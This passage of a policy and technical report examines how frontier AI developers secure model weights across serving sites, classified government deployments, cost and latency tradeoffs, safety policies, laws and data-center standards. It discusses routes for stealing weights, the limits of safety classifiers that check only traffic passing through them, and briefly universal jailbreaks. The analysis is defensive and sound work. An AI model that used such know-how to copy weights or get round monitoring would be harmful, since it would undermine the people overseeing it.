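| Who runs the hosts | The cloud company's cleared staff | The agency or its contractor | The agency or a contractor, using the vendor's software |
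| Who could copy the weights without a TEE | The cloud company's administrators | The site's administrators | Anyone who administers the appliance |
| How updates arrive | One transfer to each region | A delivery to the site | A delivery to every appliance |
| Who can delete the weights | The cloud company, perhaps at the developer's request | The site | Whoever controls the appliance |

Of the three, a classified cloud region is the most like ordinary serving. The developer may already work with the same cloud company elsewhere, and one update reaches every user of the region. With appliances at 40 bases, the developer would need 40 deliveries for each update and 40 confirmations when it retires the model.

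Appliances are also easier to steal or open than servers in a data center, so they benefit most from keys that a server can obtain only after attestation, as in NVIDIA's design for customers' premises. On an air-gapped site, however, the key service must also be on site, where the customer controls the building and the power.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The best-documented case of a frontier model on a government-owned machine is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons. In January 2025, the laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and then move the machine to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the supercomputer.

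In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI said it would deploy "o1 or another o-series model" with Microsoft. For nuclear security work, it promised to review use cases selectively and to have its researchers with security clearances advise on the work.

Joshua Keating, a journalist, visited Los Alamos in January 2026. In Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, he reported that OpenAI had delivered the weights of its o3 model there in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases accompanied by armed security. Los Alamos and OpenAI did not mention the briefcases in their announcements, so this detail rests on Keating's reporting.

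The model's weights were probably on Venado before it moved to the secure network in August. According to Vox, the laboratory's computers were already closed off from the wider internet, but researchers first used the system for a broad range of science. By loading the model before the move, the laboratory would have avoided bringing a terabyte of outside files into a network with weapons data.

The dates don't match exactly. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), first published on May 8, describes the move as already under way. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, on the classified network, after a move "earlier this year". The move may have taken several months. The August announcement came about seven months after the agreement.

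Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU that has at least 96 GB of memory. The machine therefore has at least 245 TB of GPU memory, which would be enough for more than 200 copies of the illustrative 1 TB model, although simulations and other work need the same chips. OpenAI has not published the size of o3.

Three laboratories share one machine, so they need only one installation. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) lists plutonium aging and guardrails against biological threats among the system's uses. Ordinary users type questions at their desktop computers and receive text, as with a public chatbot, so they don't need access to the weight files.

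Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI has said whether the drives were encrypted, who holds any keys, or whether OpenAI may inspect the copy. Without a TEE, OpenAI would depend on the honesty of the laboratory's staff, including its administrators, and on the laboratory's existing security, which is probably far stronger than a normal data center's.

Moving Venado to a classified network also cut off several research projects that couldn't continue there. Keating describes this as a big reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, planned for the summer of 2026. One is for weapons research and the other for less classified science. If both run OpenAI's models, each will need its own copy.

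### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to provide models for classified work at the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Los Alamos has a separate arrangement because it belongs to the Department of Energy. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes several terms that affect who controls the model.

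| Term | Benefit for control of the weights | What OpenAI has not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | Copies stay in data centers, where staff can find, update and delete them | Which company runs the hosts and who holds the keys |
| OpenAI runs its own safety software | OpenAI can change how the service handles requests without replacing the weights | How updates and test results cross the air gap |
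| Cleared OpenAI engineers and researchers take part | Someone from the developer can inspect the deployment | How much they can see and what they may report |
| No installation on edge devices | No copies in vehicles, drones or field equipment that an enemy could capture | Whether such equipment may send requests to the cloud |
| OpenAI may terminate if the government breaks the terms | OpenAI has a legal basis for ending the service | Who deletes the weights and how OpenAI confirms it |

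OpenAI chose the cloud-only rule mainly to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, which it says would require edge deployment. A weapon with a reliable data link could in principle consult a model in the cloud, so the architecture alone may not prevent this use. The security benefit is clearer, because the rule keeps weights off drones and laptops that could be captured or stolen.

OpenAI's safety software includes classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers for prohibited uses. They check only the traffic that passes through them, so they would not stop misuse by anyone who ran a copy of the weights on other machines. OpenAI's promise to "independently verify" compliance therefore depends on keeping the customer and the cloud company from making their own copies.

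Verification also needs cleared reviewers. If the service handles a million requests a day and the classifiers flag 0.1% of them, ten reviewers would each have 100 cases to check daily. Reviewers can't freely discuss classified requests with colleagues at OpenAI, so a problem may take longer to reach the engineers who could fix it.

The contract language OpenAI published covers how the department may use the model. It permits "all lawful purposes" and restricts surveillance of Americans, control of autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions. A March update added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. None of the published clauses limits copies of the weights or requires proof of deletion, though the unpublished parts of the contract may.

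OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. It argues that software and cleared staff are harder to ignore than a usage policy. This comparison of methods is reasonable, but outsiders can't confirm the claim without seeing both contracts and how the systems work.

The department has also pressed for less restrictive models. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the department wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records from a lawsuit by the news site The Intercept. The request doesn't show what OpenAI delivered, and OpenAI says it isn't supplying models without guardrails or safety training.

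A developer can reduce refusals without changing a model's weights by changing the instructions and filters around it. Retraining the model instead creates another version to store and protect. That version would also be more useful to a thief for harmful work, because the thief would have fewer refusals to remove.

### The other companies

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its IL6 and IL7 networks. It added Oracle later that day, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight.

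| Company | Publicly reported position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classified agreement; ChatGPT is also on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal |
| Google | Classified agreement; Gemini is also on GenAI.mil |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Classified agreement; Grok is also on GenAI.mil |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle | Classified agreements; all three operate clouds |
| NVIDIA and Reflection | Classified agreements |
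| Anthropic | No place among the eight; the department is moving classified work to other models |

An agreement doesn't establish that a company's weights are already on a classified host, or which of the three arrangements the company will use. Amazon and Microsoft can host other developers' models as well as their own. Oracle's announcement (2026) emphasizes interoperability and choice, which suggests a similar role. Secrecy matters less for models whose weights are already public, such as NVIDIA's open models, but the site still has to check that nobody has altered the weights.

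The public terms again cover how the models may be used. The Pentagon says the May agreements are for "lawful operational use". Google's earlier deal reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to CNA's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. Neither phrase specifies who may copy, modify or keep the weights.

Even unclassified systems can take months to introduce. Smith (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* that by early March the department had arranged to add a custom version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. Officials announced its arrival, along with Grok's, on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The delay may have had contractual as well as technical causes.

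### Anthropic and the copies already deployed

Anthropic had a model on classified networks before most of its competitors did. In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon and the data analysis company Palantir announced that Claude would be available at IL6 through Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. Removing a copy of Claude deployed this way may require action from the department, Palantir and Amazon.

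In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Pentagon's final contract offer over guardrails on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's tools. In March, Anthropic became the first American company the Defense Department had designated a supply chain risk, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). Anthropic filed two lawsuits, which were still pending in May.

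The designation was a response to the dispute over how the military could use Claude. Noury does not report any accusation that someone had stolen or tampered with the weights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the Pentagon could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that statement would have applied to Amazon, which hosts Claude for customers around the world.

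Even so, Claude did not disappear from classified systems at once. On September 11, about seven months after Trump's order, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was nearing its end. The department evidently still ran classified work on Claude while it regarded Anthropic as a risk.

In May, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic remained a supply chain risk. But he called Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities, a "separate national security moment", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). A ban on a supplier may therefore not cover all its models in practice.

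Moving work to another model does not delete the old model's weights or any copies in backups and caches. To confirm deletion, Anthropic would need a record from each operator, and perhaps permission for cleared staff to check it. The designation could make that cooperation harder to arrange. Getting fixes installed could also be harder, because a customer leaving a supplier has less reason to install its latest version and may have no support contract.

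The dispute helps explain each side's concern about control. A military customer doesn't want a supplier to be able to disable a system during an operation or change its behavior without warning. A developer doesn't want to leave a model with a customer that can ignore the agreed limits. Any technical control that fully satisfies one of these demands will defeat the other.

### What the developer gives up

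One possible compromise is a long key lease that the developer renews with a signed file. If the developer renewed 90-day leases halfway through, each site would need about eight renewals a year. The developer could withdraw a model within 90 days, and the site would have at least 45 days to deal with a late delivery. But a military customer might demand an emergency override, which would leave the developer with little more than a contractual promise.

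A model is harder to withdraw once people depend on it, even when both sides agree to withdraw it. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model. A site should therefore have a tested replacement before it deletes the old weights.

Developers also lose much of the information they use to find faults. Users' complaints helped reveal the bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025, but complaints about classified work may contain secrets. The site can run a fixed set of unclassified test prompts and send out only the scores, once a reviewer has checked them. This would catch a wrong model version or a badly configured host, but would probably miss a fault that appears only with the site's own documents.

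A classified network removes the easiest route for a large theft, because an intruder can't simply send a terabyte to a server on the internet. Guards, searches and cleared staff also make it harder to carry out a drive, but these protections are imperfect. In 2010, the Army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning used rewritable CDs to copy hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks. A 1 TB model would fill more than 1,400 CDs, but a modern portable drive that can hold it is smaller than one CD case. Clearances also don't guarantee that staff understand the commands they run, as Microsoft's digital escorts showed.

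In the earlier example of 20 administrative domains, adding a classified site with a yearly risk of 0.2% would raise the chance of a theft from 18.2% to 18.4%, while adding another ordinary domain would raise it to 19.0%. The 0.2% is illustrative, and the developer may be unable to estimate the real figure because the government may classify any breach.

If a model is also sold to the public, a thief will usually find it easier to steal from the commercial fleet. But a thief who wants a version that exists only in government systems has to attack those systems. Vincent reports that the department has begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use. If an agency trains such a model on classified documents, the weights may retain parts of them, and the agency would have to treat the weights as classified too. The developer might then be unable to take back, or even examine, a model built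 from its own weights.

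## What security costs in latency, availability and money

A developer that serves a model from fewer sites has fewer copies to protect and fewer operators to trust. But some users wait longer, the fleet needs more spare machines in case a site fails, and the developer may be unable to serve some customers. How many sites a fleet needs depends on how large these drawbacks are.

### What distance adds to an answer

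Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms), so a round trip to a site 10,000 km away takes at least 100 ms. Real routes are slower because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along them adds delay. London and New York are about 5,600 km apart, so the minimum is 56 ms. The telecom company Verizon measured about 70 ms on its transatlantic route each month from June to October 2026, 25% above that minimum. *SkyWalker* (2025), a design for sharing requests among regions, puts the usual delay between regions at up to 200 ms.

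An extra 100 ms lengthens a 20-second answer by 0.5%. The delay occurs only once, because the host sends the tokens in a continuous stream.

Most of the wait comes from the model. The table uses November 2026 measurements from *GPT-6 Astra* and *LLM Leaderboard*, two pages by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services. Each measurement is the time until the first token of the answer, including any time the model spends reasoning beforehand.

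| Model and effort setting | Wait for the first answer token | 100 ms as a share of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 200 seconds | 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 36.7 seconds | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium (the default) | 5.9 seconds | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 3.1 seconds | 3.3% |
| Celeris-1, a very fast model | 0.69 seconds | 14% |

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs its tests from one Google region in the United States, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, so users elsewhere may wait longer. Long prompts also add to the wait, and the research organization Epoch AI found that for two GPT-5.6 models, the wait grows more than proportionally with prompt length.

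An AI agent is more sensitive to distance because it often needs the result of one call before it can make the next. If it makes 200 calls in sequence, an extra 100 ms per call adds 20 seconds to the job. That lengthens the job by 20% if each call normally takes half a second, but by only 0.5% if each takes 20 seconds.

Many agents make fewer calls than that. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort and 60 for Claude Opus 5, so 100 ms per turn would add 2.4 to 6 seconds per task. The developer can avoid most of this delay by running the agent's program next to the model, unless the agent has to keep reading files or running commands on the user's computer.

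Speech leaves the least room for delay. People in conversation typically leave a gap of about 200 ms between turns, so a 100 ms round trip uses half of that gap before the model starts processing. A voice service is therefore a good reason to put a small, fast model near users.

### Queues

A busy nearby site can be slower than a distant one. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) timed more than 900,000 very short requests to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, on Amazon's Bedrock service. They sent the requests from seven regions to servers in six, in August 2025 and again in January 2026.

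The median wait was shortest when a request stayed in its own region. But for requests from London, Virginia and Oregon, the 95th-percentile wait, within which 95% of requests got their first token, was shortest when they went to another continent. In the 2026 test, network delays stayed steady while the waits for tokens varied. Martin and Dogar concluded that queues for GPUs most likely caused the variation, although they could not see inside Bedrock. Adding hosts to an existing site may therefore shorten the longest waits more than building a new site closer to users.

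### Other reasons to spread out

Latency alone rarely justifies many sites, but developers have other reasons to use them.

Enough chips and power are hard to get in one place. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* lists slow permits, shortages of components and skilled labor, and local opposition among the obstacles in the United States. Some counties have temporarily banned new data centers, and some states are considering bans. *SkyWalker* cites the risk of a GPU shortage in any single region and closeness to users as the two main reasons for serving from several regions. Anthropic also appears to have agreed to use Colossus 1 near Memphis for its capacity, since Claude already ran elsewhere in the country.

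*KVCompass* (2026) gives a rough idea of how widely capacity is spread. It simulates 128 serving machines in 16 regions, distributed according to a census of real language model deployments. The three largest regions, two in the United States and one in China, have 41% of the machines. A developer that could use only three regions would have to find much larger sites there or do without the remaining capacity. The census covers language models in general, so frontier models may be more concentrated.

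The data-residency rules that Axios reported for customers in regulated industries apply to the customer's data, but they also bring the weights to the same country or region, because the accelerators need both. One site can serve several countries if the rule covers a bloc such as the European Union, but national rules may require a site in each country.

Contracts, stored data and existing login systems also tie many customers to one cloud company. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock as providers of GPT-6 Astra. Reaching customers through three clouds may require up to three operators, but not dozens of sites.

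Finally, sites fail. *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026), a design for making AI agents more reliable, cites damage to submarine cables in the Red Sea and a "thermal event" in Microsoft's West Europe region as recent physical faults that affected cloud services. The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 show that several sites in one area can fail together.

A few well-separated sites give most of the protection against independent failures. If each site is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, two sites are down together for about 32 seconds a year and three for a small fraction of a second. More sites don't help against a fault they all share, such as a bad software release or a key service that stays down until hosts' key leases expire.

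### Three sites or twenty

A fleet with fewer sites has to spend more on spare capacity. If the fleet must meet all demand after losing any one of n equal sites, each site must be able to carry 1/(n − 1) of demand. The fleet's total spare capacity must then also equal 1/(n − 1) of demand, which is 50% for three sites and about 5% for twenty.

The table assumes eight accelerators per host at an illustrative $3 per accelerator-hour. The three-site fleet is in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore, and the six-site fleet adds São Paulo, Johannesburg and Sydney. The table also assumes that round trips take 25% longer than the minimum, as on Verizon's transatlantic route, but they could take longer still in poorly connected countries.

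| | 3 sites | 6 sites | 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the farthest large cities | 9,500 km | 6,000 km | 2,500 km |
| Round trip from those cities | 120 ms | 75 ms | 30 ms |
| Hosts needed | 15,000 | 12,000 | 10,540 |
| Yearly cost of spare hosts | $1.05 billion | $420 million | $114 million |
| Administrative domains, if every site is separate | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Chance of at least one theft a year, at 1% per domain | 3.0% | 5.9% | 18% |

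Going from three sites to six saves about $630 million a year and raises the risk of theft by three percentage points. Going from six to twenty saves another $310 million a year but raises the risk by another twelve points. That second saving is only about $22 million a year per additional site, before the cost of the site's guards, technicians, key service and audits.

If the twenty sites belong to four operators with five sites each, a failure of one operator's control plane removes a quarter of the fleet, and surviving that takes 33% spare capacity instead of 5%. But spare hosts in a small fleet can train models or do work that can wait, then switch to serving when a site fails. The developer could also save money by letting answers slow down during an outage, or by moving some users to a smaller model.

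Spare hosts can also undo part of the security benefit. If each host adds the extra 0.001% yearly risk used earlier, the three-site fleet's risk rises to 16% when all 15,000 hosts have the weights loaded, or 12% when the spare hosts load them only after a failure. The twenty-site fleet's risk is 26%. Loading the weights only after a failure, however, delays recovery by at least a few minutes.

Confidential computing costs much less than spare capacity. If it reduces throughput by 3%, serving the same traffic takes about 310 more hosts, which cost $65 million a year. Jain and colleagues write that most inference runs without it because of its effect on latency, but that reason is weaker on Blackwell GPUs.

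### Placing models by sensitivity

A developer can keep its most capable model at a few sites and run smaller models at many more. Users lose little speed, because the most capable models often reason for a long time before answering, and tasks that need a quick reply can often use a smaller model.

Amazon already offers some models in far fewer regions than others. Martin and Dogar reported in February 2026 that Bedrock was available in 30 regions, but Claude Opus 4.1 was available in only three of them and the smaller Claude Haiku in many more. They attribute this to the limited supply of advanced GPUs, so it isn't evidence that Amazon or Anthropic was trying to protect the weights. It does show that a cloud service can sell a model widely without offering it in every region.

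Martin and Dogar's own system goes further and splits the work on a single answer between data centers. It uses speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a large model checks them. The small model runs in an underused data center and the large model in a better-equipped one. In a test between data centers on the US east coast, the system moved half of the small model's work away from the busy site and reduced the total time. The benefit shrank as the distance between sites grew. Martin and Dogar designed the system to relieve busy GPUs, but it would also let a remote site contribute computing power without holding the large model's weights. The user's text would still travel between the sites.

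Size is only a rough guide to sensitivity. A small model trained for cyberattacks may be more dangerous if stolen than a large general one, and it is faster to copy. Sensitivity also changes over time, so a developer could deploy a model at three sites at first and add others once equally capable models are freely available, when a theft would do less harm.

Another option is to put an entry point near users and leave the accelerators far away. A new encrypted connection typically needs two round trips to set up and a third for the request itself. If the round trip to the accelerators takes 100 ms, the total is 300 ms. If the user instead connects to an entry point with a 10 ms round trip, and it keeps a connection open to the accelerators, setup takes 20 ms and the request 100 ms, or 120 ms in total. The entry point holds no weights, although it may see the user's text. Later requests over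 the same connection are no faster, because they still travel the full distance.

Cloud companies already let a model run in a different place from where the request arrives. In September 2025, Amazon introduced worldwide routing for Claude Sonnet 4 on Bedrock, according to the references in *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026). Such routing shares requests among sites that hold the model, so it reduces the number of copies only if the developer removes the model from some of those sites. Customers with strict residency rules can't use worldwide routing.

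Researchers are also making distant accelerators more practical. *GORGO* (2026) tested a router in Virginia that chose among GPUs in Virginia, Frankfurt and Seoul by weighing network delay against the load at each site. *KVCompass* lets regions share cached intermediate results from earlier prompts, so that a machine doesn't have to process the same text again. In simulation, it had the lowest 99th-percentile wait of the methods compared. However, this sharing requires network paths between regions, which an operator might otherwise block, so the operator should let those paths reach only the cache and not the weights.

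The developer can also reserve stricter sites for selected customers, as with classified government networks and the secure inference data centers that RAND proposes. These sites are most useful for a model that runs nowhere else. Such a model needs at least two sites to stay available if one fails, which means 100% spare capacity. But if its customers need only 200 hosts, the developer has to buy only 200 spares.

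### Concentration and wide deployment

The best argument for wide deployment is that some customers may otherwise get no service. A developer can't concentrate its fleet where nobody will sell it enough chips or power, and a bank that must keep its data in India can't use a site in Singapore, however fast the connection. A few huge sites are also more attractive targets for attacks meant to stop the service, and they give their host governments more influence over the developer.

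Spreading a service across more sites can also slow the theft of weights, because each site needs a smaller outbound limit. Suppose a service sends out 1 TB of text a day, split evenly among its sites, and each site's limit matches its share. An intruder using one site's whole allowance would need three days to take a 1 TB model if there were three sites, and twenty days if there were twenty. The delay helps only if the security team notices the intruder before the theft is complete and the intruder hasn't reached several sites at once.

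On the other hand, concentration lets the developer defend each site better. A yearly security budget of $200 million comes to about $67 million per site if there are three sites, but only $10 million if there are twenty. With few sites, the developer can also choose the countries and operators it trusts most, and its security team has fewer local exceptions to track.

For the most capable models, a handful of sites looks better than either three or twenty on these figures. The extra distance adds less than a tenth of a second for most users, and spare capacity becomes much cheaper after the first few sites. However, the theft probabilities are illustrative, and a shortage of accelerators could force a developer to accept more sites than it wants. It can then move smaller models to the new sites, which frees hosts at its best-protected sites for the weights it most needs to keep secret.

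## What developers promise and what laws and standards require

A developer mostly decides for itself how many sites to use and how well to protect them. Its published safety policy and a few recent laws limit that choice. These policies and laws differ in which attackers they cover and whether they apply to copies of the weights on other companies' machines.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

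| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3 protections, covering more uses | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
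| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research and central logs of AI development | About SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

Anthropic therefore recommends SL4 but does not promise it, writing that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". Even SL4 may be too low for the last row. Leading states would probably give top priority to stealing a model that could automate AI research, and only SL5 is meant to stop a state's top-priority operations.

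Anthropic's previous policy was stricter. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't introduce the required protections in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

That argument has some force for weights, because a thief who wants a capable model can steal it from the least secure developer. Suppose three developers have equally capable models and each has an 18% yearly risk of theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 45%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, the chance falls to 34%. If all three do, it falls to 6%. One developer's effort is still worth making, but most of the reduction depends on the others doing the same.

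Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

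ASL-3 covers theft by non-state attackers. On May 14, 2025, about a week before activating the standard, Anthropic widened its exclusion for insiders. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) is more likely to lead to this than a theft. It also noted that few employees could steal the weights. But a single insider could publish them, as in the Mistral leak, and give everyone an unguarded model.

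The position of cloud partners is less clear. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access to systems that process weights, which, read literally, includes a cloud company's administrators. ASL-3 would then not have to protect against many of the people who can reach the hosts. If Anthropic instead treats these administrators as outsiders or vendors, ASL-3 does have to protect against them. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to document how a model would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Version 3.4 mentions partners only in a requirement that a senior official review major contracts for consistency with the policy.

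Outsiders check the policy only in part. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes its security measures. It must send the report to an outside reviewer in two cases:

- The report covers a model that has crossed the research automation threshold, and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk.
- The company's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, asks for a review.

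A third party also reviews compliance about once a year, but examines procedure, "not substantive outcomes". Neither review has to include a test of whether an intruder could steal the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to have outside testers simulate insider and supply chain attacks for ASL-3, but it called its descriptions of those plans non-binding.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals that include two ambitious research projects, both begun by April 2026. The policy describes these goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic redacts the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. That is sensible, but it leaves customers little evidence of how well the company protects its weights.

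### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. It lists measures including restricted access, monitoring and regular audits by outside firms. The audits go further than Anthropic's review of procedure. But the framework doesn't tie the measures to a class of attacker, so a customer can't tell from it whether OpenAI expects to stop a foreign intelligence service or an engineer with access. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

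Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, so a model that could help make weapons might have no promised protection against Google's own staff. Partners are a smaller problem for Google than for the other two companies because it runs most of the hosts that serve Gemini. Google relies mainly on its own governance bodies to judge whether its protections are adequate.

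### What the laws reach

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million and they develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer.

The law doesn't define "unreleased". If it refers to the model, the duty ends when the developer starts selling access. If it refers to the weights, the duty continues until the developer publishes them, so it covers every copy in the serving fleet. The second reading fits the wording better. Either way, the duty falls on the developer, not the cloud company that runs the hosts.

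SB 53 lets developers decide how much protection to provide. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would pay for about eight hours of the spare capacity in the three-site fleet described earlier. Anthropic addresses the law's definitions in a separate document, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

The law requires a developer to report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore not have to report that a spy agency had quietly copied a model. Anthropic's June proposal for regulation (2026) would count any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it had caused harm. This is a better definition for weights because the harm may come years after the theft.

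New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, so it probably leaves the same uncertainty about models already on sale. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents.

European law covers deployed copies more clearly. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. They must protect a model until they publish its weights for download or securely delete them, so the duty continues while they sell access. The code's measures include encrypted storage and, where appropriate, confidential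 computing.

The code still lets each developer choose its own security goal, and a developer could leave leading states out of the attackers it plans to defend against. But the European Commission can question that choice. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is comparable to the cost of serious security work.

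### Standards for the data center

American law leaves technical measures to developers, who have no established standard for AI data centers to follow. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a first step toward one. It is a draft, SP 800-239, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US agencies. Companies may use the draft voluntarily. NIST accepted comments on it until September 25.

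The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides a site into four zones for access, management, computing and storage. It covers the computing environment for both training and inference, but leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff for other work.

Requests from outside users reach a serving site through its access zone. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging these requests and the model's answers at the gateway that routes them. They note that some high-security sites may also limit how fast data moves in and out, which would slow a theft of weights.

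The management zone has a less familiar weakness in the baseboard management controller, a small processor in many servers that lets administrators restart and repair them remotely. It runs independently of the operating system and can change the server's firmware and startup settings, so an intruder who takes it over can stay on the server even after staff reinstall the operating system. In a large fleet, the network that connects these controllers needs protection as strong as the key service's.

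Guo and Tomlinson also warn of silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Hashes of the weights would still match, so operators need to test the chips or repeat some calculations to detect the errors. The draft calls for human approval before a model goes into production, which would help keep a fleet from serving the wrong version.

The draft's guidance on protecting weights is still general. It doesn't set limits on copies, staff or outbound data, or specify which attackers each measure should stop. It also describes confidential computing as isolating data from data center operators, which is too strong a claim after the 2025 attacks on memory.

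In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy research organization, reviewed widely used standards, including NIST's catalog of security controls, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. It found that they work well in ordinary data centers but "were not designed to secure the AI training context".

FAI studied training sites with one owner and one tenant, and left inference to later work. Some of its findings still apply to serving sites, but others need changes.

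| Gap at training sites | What it implies for serving sites |
|---|---|
| Most traffic moves between machines inside the site, where few tools can inspect it | Peer-to-peer loading creates the same problem, but users' requests also need checks at the boundary |
| Standards don't adequately protect checkpoints | Regional storage and host caches need the same protection, at many more places |
| An attack on the management systems can spread across a cluster | Shared management can spread it across regions |
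| Isolating machines after an attack wastes expensive computing time | An operator with spare capacity can isolate a region and move its users elsewhere |

A cloud region could therefore pass a SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 audit without anyone asking how many plaintext copies of a model it holds. FAI recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay for AI, much as the draft SL5 standard does. FAI also wants a shared vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft, so companies and investigators can record them consistently.

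### Compulsory standards or industry certification

A standard has little effect if developers can ignore it. For the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts, then designed three possible systems for AI.

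| | Government-enforced standards | Authorization for federal use | Industry certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All developers of high-risk models | Developers that want federal business | Developers that choose to join |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and penetration testers | Outside assessors | Outside auditors and an industry committee |
| Strongest penalty | Suspension of operations | Loss of authorization | Loss of certification and public disclosure |
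| Expected security | High | Medium | Medium to low |
| Burden on industry | High | Medium | Low |

Under a fourth option, developers would regulate themselves and cooperate with the government on matters such as threat intelligence and staff vetting. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to provide the least security. All these ratings are expert judgments, since nobody has tried the systems on AI developers.

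Nevo expects companies to neglect security because the harm falls on others and because competitors that spend less gain an advantage. Compulsory standards would counter both incentives. Inspectors could also see evidence that a company can't safely publish, such as the results of attempts to steal its weights.

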